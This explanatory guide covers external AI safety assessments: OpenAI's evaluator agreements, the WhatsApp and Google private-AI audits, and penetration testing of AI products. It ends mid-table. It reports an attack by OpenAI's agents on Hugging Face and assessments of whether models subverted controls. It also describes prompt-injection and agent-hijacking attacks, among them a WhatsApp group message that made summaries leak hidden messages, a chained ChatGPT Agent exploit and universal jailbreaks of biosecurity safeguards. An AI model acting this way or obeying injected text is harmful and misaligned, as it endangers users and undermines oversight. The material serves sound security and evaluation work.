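Critics also compared the access offered in OpenAI's November agreements with that of employees. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". The company now offers, depending on the assessment, model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI says these efforts also support its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Transluce, however, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will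 see a handful of models, selected evaluations, records of earlier test runs and documents arguing that a model is safe. Apollo can use code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that this access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company may withhold items for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

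OpenAI told NPR, in reply to the critics, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). These agreements go well beyond what most developers have offered outsiders, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

### Talking to the staff

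Assessors need to speak with employees, who know how a system works in practice and not only how the documents say it should. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask OpenAI to approve more. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

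Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that was partly about talking to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during an outside investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called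 the stated reasons a pretext and warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said it had also found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, but did not describe the breach. They insisted the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

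Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the case may hesitate to answer an assessor's questions. A contract can reduce that risk. The shop could tell its staff in writing that they may answer any question from the assessor about the assistant, name the few subjects they may not discuss, and promise not to penalise anyone for an answer given in good faith. A list of approved employees gives those on it similar protection, but it keeps the assessor from speaking to anyone left off by oversight, such as a night support worker.

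### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two reports may reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. For example, one assessor may have read the payment code, while the other accepted the owner's description of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible in audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors have limited access, depend heavily on information from the company, and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At level 2, auditors get more non-public information, look more widely at risks across the company, and take less on the company's word. Under the proposal, all frontier developers would start at level 1, and the most advanced would reach level 2 soon.

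At levels 3 and 4, auditors accept even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of the company's systems and processes. At level 4, they can also rule out significant deception by the company. Kahn describes this level as "treaty grade", meaning that governments could base an international agreement on it. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and recommend research and early trials.

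An assessment may not fit neatly into one level. The July pilot at OpenAI resembled level 2 in its depth, since it used internal code and documents. But it examined the monitoring of agents rather than the whole company, which is narrower than level 2 requires. An owner who writes "level 2" in a contract should also specify which systems the auditors will see.

The shop does not build frontier models, but its assessor can use the same idea on a smaller scale. She can record beside each conclusion whether she observed the fact herself, read it in a document or heard it from an employee.

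### Duration

In the July pilot, two researchers had about three weeks each, or six person-weeks. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, or roughly a hundred person-weeks if they all work full time. Apollo will need much of that time because it has to assess four broad claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting controls and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

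Too little time can also make the evidence worse. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones, which reports all this, considers the study incomplete. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing the problem, because readers can now give less weight to details that only an AI agent checked.

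A contract should measure the access period in working days and start it when the assessor's accounts work, so that waiting for a password doesn't use up testing time. Transluce's six weeks of access begin in early December and include the end-of-year holidays. The contract should also say which version of the system the assessor is testing. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, while the company was already expanding it, so their conclusions apply only to the earlier version.

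### The right to publish

An owner may want to remove a passage from a report because it would help an attacker or a competitor, or because it is embarrassing. Readers can't tell the reason from the gap in the text, so it matters whether the assessor is allowed to say that the owner removed something and that the removal affected her conclusions. OpenAI's agreements in 2026 differ on this point.

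| Assessment | What the public gets | What OpenAI may remove | What the assessor may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A post | The whole post needed its approval | The post discloses the approval |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, July to August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | Nothing about individual redactions without OpenAI's consent |
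| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August | A report | Any non-public information, apart from the scope and terms in outline | Whether important information is missing |
| Apollo, agreed in November | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |
| Transluce, agreed in November | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the cuts affected the conclusions |

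The Hugging Face report is a good model for other contracts. METR (2026) explains that it and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe each redaction, and the investigators state at the top of the report whether they think anything important is missing. METR had used a similar statement in its Frontier Risk Report. The summary of the July pilot gives readers no such information. METR and Redwood have said they expect more transparency in future.

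Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps office gossip from being published, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what may be the most revealing evidence.

At least one model Transluce will examine is for internal use only, so the public will not see results about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the public gets a redacted version and the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. This arrangement works only if the committee acts on the findings, which outsiders will find hard to check.

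The owner can reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before the assessor publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such a delay is among the seven principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September. A contract should give the delay an end date, so that an owner who never fixes the flaw can't postpone the report forever. The owner may also correct factual errors in a draft. The assessor can keep the draft and the requested changes, in case anyone later asks whether a change corrected an error or softened a finding.

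Assessors have begun to standardise how they report their terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out the minimum conditions under which an outside evaluator should work, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A shop that commissions a small audit can ask for a similar page at the front of the report, listing the fee, the access granted and refused, and the owner's rights over the text.

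### Following a lead outside the scope

An assessor who finds something odd just beyond the agreed limits can't simply carry on, because she might break the law or damage a system whose owner never agreed to a test. But if the contract has no procedure for widening the scope, her report will probably only mention the lead under "further work".

Under the November agreements, METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model gets rewards for good results). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed, and according to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor who came across a broken commitment could not pursue it unless OpenAI agreed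 to widen the scope.

Transluce has a better procedure. It can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee.

The shop could adopt a simpler version that leaves two of the ten paid days unassigned. If the assessor notices that customers can type a gift message, she writes to a named manager, who has one working day to approve the extra test or give a reason for refusing. If he refuses, the report states that nobody tested the gift message and includes his reason.

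## Auditing the design and the code

Auditors start reading once both sides have signed the contract. Two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing illustrate what follows. The service runs AI on messages that should stay hidden from WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Meta hired the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine it in the first half of 2025, before launch, and both full reports are now public.

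### Trusted execution environments and attestation

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them. A user may want a summary of a group chat, but the language model that writes it runs on Meta's servers and needs the unencrypted text. Meta therefore runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) to keep the messages hidden even from the people who operate the servers.

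Here the TEE is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with other software. A program called the hypervisor starts and manages virtual machines. Normally it can read everything inside them, and so can an administrator who controls it. Meta uses SEV-SNP, a technology in AMD's server processors that encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never gets, so an administrator who copies the memory sees only scrambled data.

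The phone also needs a way to tell a real TEE from an ordinary server that somebody has set up to imitate one. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, the Trail of Bits report, describe how attestation does this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip computes a measurement of its software. The measurement is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the software.
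2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys for encrypted connections. The chip then signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the public key.
3. The phone checks the signature against certificates from AMD, which shows that a genuine AMD chip signed the report.
4. The phone checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has signed the same measurement as one of those Meta submitted for publication. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the messages.

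Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so somebody still has to inspect the software behind each published measurement. Meta hired auditors to do this and planned to release the virtual machine's software so that other researchers could inspect it too.

### Meta's seven assurances

Auditors need claims to test, and Meta supplied seven. *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the NCC report by Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), gives a conclusion on each.

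| Assurance | What Meta claims | What NCC concluded |
|---|---|---|
| User controlled | Only the user can start a summary | The code of both phone apps confirms it |
| Private | Meta cannot read the data, even with administrator rights or physical access | The code confirms it for software; hardware attacks are infeasible as long as the transparency logs include device IDs |
| Stateless and forward secure | A break-in today reveals nothing from earlier requests | The servers keep no user data after processing |
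| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after chosen users without trying to compromise the whole service | True if Meta does not collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare |
| Guaranteed purpose limitation | Nobody can take the data for any other purpose | The team found no way round this in the source code |
| Enforceable guarantees | A component that departs from the guarantees receives no user data | This depends mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's technology, which is recent and has an imperfect record |
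| Verifiable transparency | Independent researchers can check the service against Meta's public promises | Full verification would require open source code and attestation for every file |

Several of these conclusions are conditional, and the whole evaluation assumes that Meta properly resolves the team's findings, so a press release that reduced the table to seven ticks would be misleading.

### From the first call to the final report

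Six Trail of Bits consultants put in 12 engineer-weeks between 3 and 28 February 2025. NCC's review took 115 person-days, or about 23 person-weeks, and drew on its cryptography, hardware and machine-learning teams.

The Trail of Bits consultants first held two calls with Meta in late January, read its design documents and questioned its engineers in a shared chat group. They spent two of their 12 engineer-weeks on the design and used it to write their own threat model, with eight kinds of actor and lists of the attacks in and out of scope. For example, a Cloudflare employee who signs a false measurement alone is in scope, but one who colludes with a Meta engineer is not. Some of these distinctions are easy to misread. A Meta engineer with lasting physical access to the servers is in scope unless they use specialised physical attacks on the processor.

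In an architecture review, auditors check whether the design would deliver its claims if it were built exactly as drawn. In Private Processing, the phone wraps its encrypted connection to the TEE in a second layer of encryption, which a gateway run by Meta removes. This layer helps to hide the user's identity and otherwise looks redundant, but Bakos Lang and colleagues worked out that it also limits a serious weakness. The phone accepts a TEE on any genuine AMD chip, so an attacker could extract the signing key from a chip he had bought and use it to imitate a TEE. Because of the second layer, he would also have to compromise part of Meta's infrastructure. The team advised Meta to document this, which is sensible because an engineer who thinks the layer is redundant may remove it.

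The auditors then read the code against each claim. Meta's architecture document required the phone to check that Cloudflare's signature on a measurement was recent. The signed record contained a timestamp for this purpose, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that no code checked it. An attacker could have kept running an old version with a known flaw, and phones would have accepted it until they received an app update from Meta, which can take up to three months to reach everyone. An auditor who read only the document would have missed this problem, and one who read only the code might have too.

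Comparing the design with the code can also show that a technical term is used incorrectly. Meta's documents mentioned "inclusion proofs", which normally show that an entry is in a log nobody can secretly alter. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no sign of such a log, only files that Cloudflare had signed and published. But Hess and colleagues report that Meta had to register approved code in a public append-only ledger. The teams may have seen different versions. A customer who cares about the log could ask Meta which description is correct.

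Auditors use live tests to check what they suspect from reading. NCC worked mainly from source code but ran some experiments in Meta's development systems. In one, the team inspected a running virtual machine and found an unneeded network connection. The hypervisor had supplied the connection and the virtual machine had switched it on automatically, which gave an insider a possible way to carry data out. Trail of Bits ran the virtual machines on both genuine and altered hypervisors. It also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it malfunctions.

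Each finding gets a written entry with a description, a recommended fix and a rating. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, so a harmful flaw counts as high severity even if few people could exploit it, while NCC combines impact and ease of exploitation into one overall risk rating. Both firms reported that the phone did not check AMD's patch level properly, a flaw that Trail of Bits rated high and NCC rated low.

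| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 14 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 28 |

Because of the different scales, these counts do not show that Trail of Bits found worse flaws.

The Trail of Bits consultants met Meta every week during the audit. Such meetings let an owner start urgent fixes and correct misunderstandings before they reach the draft. The consultants delivered the draft on 4 March and discussed it with Meta the same day. In April and May they spent five engineer-days checking fixes. Both firms' final reports are dated 26 August 2025, almost six months after the Trail of Bits draft, and include Meta's written replies to findings it had not fully fixed.

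### Four assumptions that failed

In four of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings, the phone would have accepted a correctly signed attestation while an attacker read the messages.

The design depended on the measurement covering everything that determines how the virtual machine behaves. But after the chip took the measurement, the virtual machine read a file of settings from its host server. Some settings can make a program load extra code, so a Meta insider who could edit the file could have run their own code inside the TEE without changing the measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with values of at most 50 harmless characters. The settings are still not measured because, as Bakos Lang and colleagues explain, they describe Meta's internal network and may change quickly. The virtual machine therefore has to treat them as untrusted input.

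A computer also needs a description of its hardware to start, and a virtual machine gets this from the hypervisor in a set of tables. The tables look like plain data but can include small programs that the operating system runs. Meta's measurement did not cover the tables, so a hostile hypervisor could have described a nonexistent device with a program that read or altered the TEE's memory from inside. Hess and colleagues confirmed this by adding a fake device that wrote a harmless value into memory and then finding the value there. Meta replaced the program that starts the virtual machine with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the measurement covers that hash.

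AMD regularly patches the firmware of its security processor, and the phone would not connect to a chip below a minimum patch level. But the phone read this level from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. An attacker who controlled old firmware could have reported a newer level. AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key also states the patch level, and old firmware cannot produce the key that belongs to a newer level. The phone now checks that the patch level in the report matches the one in the certificate.

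The phone also treated a valid attestation as evidence that it was currently connected to a TEE. Nothing in the attestation was specific to the connection, so someone who had extracted the keys from a single TEE could have shown the same attestation to any number of phones, from any computer. Hess and colleagues explain that physical attacks on a chip are often noisy or unreliable, which makes them hard to repeat in a working data centre. With reusable attestations, an attacker could have bought an AMD chip and needed to attack it only once, in private. The phone now sends a fresh random number for each connection, and the chip includes it in the data it signs.

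*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a Trail of Bits post of 7 April 2026, describes these as gaps in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not fundamental flaws in TEEs. None of the four repairs needed a new chip from AMD, which supports this view. The firm adds that negative testing, in which a team checks what happens when a component misbehaves, could have caught many of the findings. For example, Meta could have presented the phone with an attestation from an earlier connection and checked that the phone rejected it.

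### The key that came from Meta

Private Processing also has to hide who is asking for a summary. The phone encrypts its request with the public key of Meta's gateway, then sends it to a relay run by Fastly, an internet services company. The relay removes the user's network address and passes the request to the gateway. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the phone fetched the gateway's public key from Meta.

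If everyone has the same key, Meta learns nothing about a user from the key she uses. But Meta could have given one person a unique key and recognised her requests by it, even though Fastly had removed her address. It could not have read her messages this way, because they are separately encrypted all the way to the TEE. However, Hess and colleagues, who reported the same flaw, point out that Meta's engineers could have steered her requests to a TEE they had already compromised. Meta would then have broken the assurance of non-targetability without help from any other company.

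When NCC retested this on 11 April 2025, phones were getting the key from Fastly in a short-lived signed file. Users now depend on Fastly to give everyone the same file. Fastly's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the protection ultimately depends on the harm to Fastly's reputation if it were caught helping Meta target particular users.

### Whether the fixes came before launch

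Trail of Bits says that Meta fully resolved 16 of the firm's 28 findings before launch and partly addressed four. The full reports support this to varying degrees for the five flaws above. Hess and colleagues write that the fixes for the patch level, the reusable attestations and the key that came from Meta were made before launch. They also record that the fixes for the settings file and the hardware tables worked, but only the later post says that these were made before launch. NCC's entry on the key gives the retest date but does not mention the launch.

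These documents don't contradict the claim, but an outsider would find it hard to confirm. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code at launch may differ from the code they read. To check, someone would have to rebuild the virtual machine's software from its source and compare it with what Meta runs. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not yet fully do this.

The summaries are also less exact than the detailed entries. The April post opens by saying that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the report lists two high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One is that phones accept any AMD chip, and the other is that outsiders cannot rebuild the software. The report's executive summary describes a low-severity finding about private files as resolved, while the status table lists it as unresolved. A shorter web page, Trail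 of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), gives the severity of each finding but not its status. Anyone who relies on an audit should therefore read the status table and the notes on each fix.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google hired NCC to review a similar service, which lets a phone send private data to AI models on Google's servers. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work: 21 on the architecture in April and May, 64 on selected components between June and September, and 15 on the public report (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*).

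WhatsApp's phone app checks the server's attestation directly. In Google's service, Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network, checks the attestation and then issues the server a permit. The phone encrypts its data with a public key that its software already holds. The private key sits in a Google key store, which decrypts data only for a server with a permit.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator but not against Google as a whole, which could have Borg Prime issue a false permit. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips that run the models, so it could always add a way to extract data from them, and because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI. The reasoning is convincing for a company that makes its own chips. But "private" covers less here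 than in Meta's assurances, which should hold against Meta itself unless another company helps it.

The main findings were modest. Under particular conditions, someone who studied the timing of requests might be able to identify users even though a relay hides their addresses. A malicious app could lock a user out of the service by using up her quota of certificates. An attacker could also exhaust the resources of a program that uses Google's connection library. The library did not tie each connection to a full record of the messages that set it up, which may allow various attacks. NCC rated this flaw's overall risk as low but could not determine how exploitable it was.

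Google replied that it was working on the findings. It called the timing attack theoretical, arguing that so many people use the system at once that an attacker would struggle to match requests to users. That is plausible for a busy service, but Google gave no measurement to support it, and the protection would be weaker when few people are using it.

The review left out AMD's SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps that use the service. The apps matter because the protection begins with the public key in the phone's software, and an app that used the wrong key could send its data to the wrong place. Anderson and colleagues also report that their coverage of a few components was limited, though they judge the coverage reasonable overall. Their public account of the attestation and encryption work summarises a private report to Google. They name the exact version of the open-source connection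 library they read, commit e172cbb6, so anyone can examine the same code.

### What the WhatsApp auditors left out

Neither firm reviewed the services of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA. The exclusion is reasonable, since Meta could hardly have authorised a break-in at Cloudflare. But non-targetability depends on Fastly and Cloudflare refusing to collude with Meta, which neither audit tested. An organisation that relies on non-targetability needs other evidence about those two companies, such as audits of their own systems.

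Private Processing also uses a great deal of third-party code. Bakos Lang and colleagues checked these dependencies for outdated versions but otherwise put them out of scope. Hess and colleagues looked for versions with known flaws but did not fully analyse the open-source software that supported the model. Both firms could have missed an unreported flaw in one of these packages.

NCC did not study supply chain attacks in depth, such as an insider slipping malicious code into the build or a hidden backdoor in a dependency, and it did not consider the hardware supply chain at all. Trail of Bits examined part of the build process and found that Meta's staff manually compiled the program that starts the virtual machine and fetched it from internal storage, so one engineer could have replaced it without leaving a record. Meta has since tightened its controls on such files.

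An audit also covers only the code that existed when it was done. NCC read the latest copies of Meta's code at the start of its review, and Hess and colleagues call their infrastructure work a "point-in-time assessment". Details changed quickly. On 10 April 2025, NCC found that phones rejected Cloudflare's signatures after 90 days. When Trail of Bits checked fixes two weeks later, the limit for virtual machines was three weeks.

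Some fixes added code that the first review had not covered. Between February and the end of the fix reviews, Meta replaced the program that starts the virtual machine and the software that runs the model. In a fix review, auditors look only at the changed areas. NCC's longer engagement did include the new start-up program.

The two firms also treated prompt injection by WhatsApp users differently. Trail of Bits excluded it, while NCC included it and judged that it posed no serious risk, because the model has no access to sensitive functions and could at worst produce a wrong summary. But the same NCC report describes a more serious attack that could have leaked messages. People who join a WhatsApp group late may not see earlier messages, but a newcomer could have posted text that made the model put some of them into a web link in another member's summary. Clicking the link would have sent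 those messages to the newcomer. By 22 April 2025, Meta had stopped making links in summaries clickable. Auditors assessing what a model can do should therefore also consider what users might do with its output.

### Physical attacks and the condition attached

Hess and colleagues did not analyse physical side channels or try to tamper with the hardware. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered glitch attacks, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply, to cause an error they can exploit. They judged such attacks improbable because an attacker would need physical access, custom tools, expert knowledge, time and perhaps luck.

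They attached the condition that someone verify that only Meta's own devices take part. Without this check, the guards at Meta's data centres give little protection, because an attacker can work on an AMD chip bought elsewhere. Academics had already extracted a signing key from an AMD chip at low cost, and Hess and colleagues note that keys from compromised chips were freely available online.

Meta had not met this condition when NCC retested on 11 April 2025, and the finding is the only one of 21 that NCC's table marks as "Not Fixed". Meta planned to let phones check each chip against a log kept by Cloudflare. It later began publishing its servers' identities in an outside log, which it considers sufficient. Hess and colleagues rate this as a partial fix, because outsiders can see which chips are on the list but cannot verify that nobody has tampered with them. They recommend records of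 who has held each chip, tamper-evident protection for the servers and, in the longer term, third-party checks.

Trail of Bits refers to newly published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs, which make these measures more necessary. In its executive summary, NCC asks only that the logs include device IDs, and Meta could argue that it now meets that condition. But in the detailed evaluation, NCC asks for verification that only Meta's devices are in use, and neither final report shows that phones perform this check.

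## Penetration testing an AI product

An auditor can report that a database account has too many permissions without exploiting the weakness. A penetration tester tries to exploit it to learn whether another defence stops the attack and how much damage an attacker could do. With an AI product, the tester also has to count how often an attack works. A fault in ordinary software may become dangerous only when an attacker can also influence the model.

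### The stages of a test

NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. OWASP's *AI security testing* keeps much of this procedure and adds guidance for targets that contain a model. The online shop with the refund assistant can serve as the example again.

During planning, the shop and the tester agree on rules of engagement, and a manager approves them before testing starts. The rules list the systems, accounts and methods the tester may use, and the hours when she may use them. She might get two customer accounts and the database log, but no permission to attack the model provider. The rules can also require her to stop before a further step would cause damage, for example by ending the refund test after one wrongful payment to a test card. They should also specify the test setup,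 and OWASP advises using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product.

During reconnaissance, which NIST calls discovery, the tester collects network addresses, software versions and employees' names, and compares the software with databases of known flaws. For the assistant, she also lists every way text can reach the model and every tool the model can call. OWASP recommends checking first that each control works in normal use, because otherwise she can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. She should also check that planted text reaches the model, for example by typing a harmless marked sentence into a gift message. If the model never receives the sentence, a failed attack by that route is no evidence about the model.

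The tester next tries to confirm flaws by exploiting them, whereas a scanning program can only report that they may exist. For attacks on the model, OWASP suggests starting with a published collection, adapting it to the product and then varying the wording, since a filter may recognise one version and miss another. It also recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a model that refuses at the first message may comply by the tenth. The tester should send the attacks to the shop's ordinary e-mail address, or the test will bypass the filter.

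Most testers also look for chains of weaknesses that together give more access than any one alone. After each success, the tester returns to discovery to see what her new access reveals. In the shop, the unfiltered gift message and the database account that can read every order may each look minor. If a gift message can make the model request someone else's order, the two faults together may expose every customer's records.

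The tester logs each attempt as evidence, with the time, the exact input, the version and the outcome. She should take the outcome from the payment records or the database log, since a language model may generate a message confirming a £500 refund when no money has moved. A penetration test can also measure how well the defenders detect and respond to an attack, so the shop can note when its staff first noticed it.

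Clean-up means undoing whatever changes the test left behind, such as by deleting accounts, restoring settings and removing tools the tester installed on a server. In an AI product, it also means removing planted text. A hostile gift message that stays in the database could take effect weeks later, when the assistant next reads that order. Deleting the message may not be enough, because a search index or a cache can keep a copy. OWASP recommends checking that a deleted document disappears from both.

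The tester sends interim reports to managers throughout the other stages. The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix. OWASP wants it to list every category of threat that nobody tested and to treat each gap as a finding, because a reader may otherwise assume that the untested categories passed.

OWASP's separate *AI Testing Guide* can help the shop spot such gaps. It has 32 named tests covering the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. Several of the tests concern hallucinations, bias or toxic output and have little to do with break-ins, so a firm that offers to "test against the OWASP guide" should say which tests it means.

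### Counting successes

NCC Group's *Non-deterministic nature of prompt injection* gives the example of an injected instruction meant to make an application answer "Secure" whatever the facts. On one try, the application answers "Insecure". Because model output varies, this one failure doesn't show that the application is protected, though a tester used to SQL injection might conclude that it does. She has to send the same input many times and count how often the injection works.

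*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, examines how repeating attacks affects the success of agent hijacking, which is prompt injection that makes an AI agent take harmful actions. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent when the testers repeated their attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

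If every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance on each try, two tries would have been enough to reach about 82 per cent. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks worked almost every time and others hardly ever. An average hides this difference, so a report should give the rate for each attack.

A tester whose attack works six times in 40 should report both numbers, with the model version and settings, so that a retest can use the same attack and conditions. A low success rate can still be serious. If each try independently has a 15 per cent chance of working, an attacker has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. OWASP warns against dismissing a very harmful outcome just because testers seldom saw it.

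### Two harmless-looking faults in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, visits websites and uses other software for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, and then attacked the released product. The main account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI found two previously unknown conventional security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it later found that it could bypass those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within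 one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post, which attributes it to CAISI, so the post is the better source. The lesson is therefore not that outsiders corrected a mistake by insiders, but that they corrected their own because they kept working on flaws that seemed useless.

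OpenAI does not name the assumption that failed, but it was probably that the agent would act only for its user. The protections may have kept outsiders from reaching the two flaws directly, but the agent was already behind those protections, so an attacker who controlled it could reach the flaws through it. A threat model that lists software flaws and prompt injection separately, each with its own defence, would not cover this attack. A more useful claim to test would be that even a fully hijacked agent cannot give an outsider control of the user's session.

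The CAISI team included experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and OpenAI credits this combination for the attack. A tester with experience only in conventional software might have reported two low-severity flaws, and someone who knew only language models might have fooled the agent without noticing what else that allowed. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the attack chain worked, because a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product. It is weaker evidence for the exact success rate, because OpenAI does not give the number of attempts, and for whether the fix worked, because it does not mention a retest by CAISI.

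### The UK institute's testing of misuse safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The attacker in this case was a user who might try to get dangerous help from the model. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that bypass the safeguards for many forbidden requests.

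The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and its internal policy guidance. The testers could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off individual protections so the testers could examine the others. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirms that it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

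UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and further trained some of its classifiers (models that flag harmful content). It also fixed configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. The testers found these errors by examining the complete product, and would probably have missed them if they had tested only the model.

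OpenAI had also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. An ordinary attacker would know less about the safeguards and could be banned while practising. UK AISI's successes therefore show that weaknesses existed, but not that an ordinary attacker would have found them. The extra access still made sense, because otherwise the testers might have spent much of their time replacing banned accounts.

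Testers can narrow this gap by recording how many moderation flags they trigger as well as whether the attack succeeds. Late in the testing, according to OpenAI, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags during its development. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably catch an attacker before he finished. That is plausible if he practises on OpenAI's products, but he might develop the attack on another company's model, which OpenAI can't monitor. Whether that attack would then work on OpenAI's system depends on how well attacks transfer between models.

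### The public hijacking competition

A public competition produced evidence on transfer, though for agent hijacking rather than misuse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses three weeks of attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the competition and offered $40,000 in prizes. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and wrote its own summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

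Participants controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an e-mail, a web page or a comment in code. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. A program usually checked the action, and a scoring system judged the reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. Each of the 13 models failed at least once, but their failure rates differed greatly.

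| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
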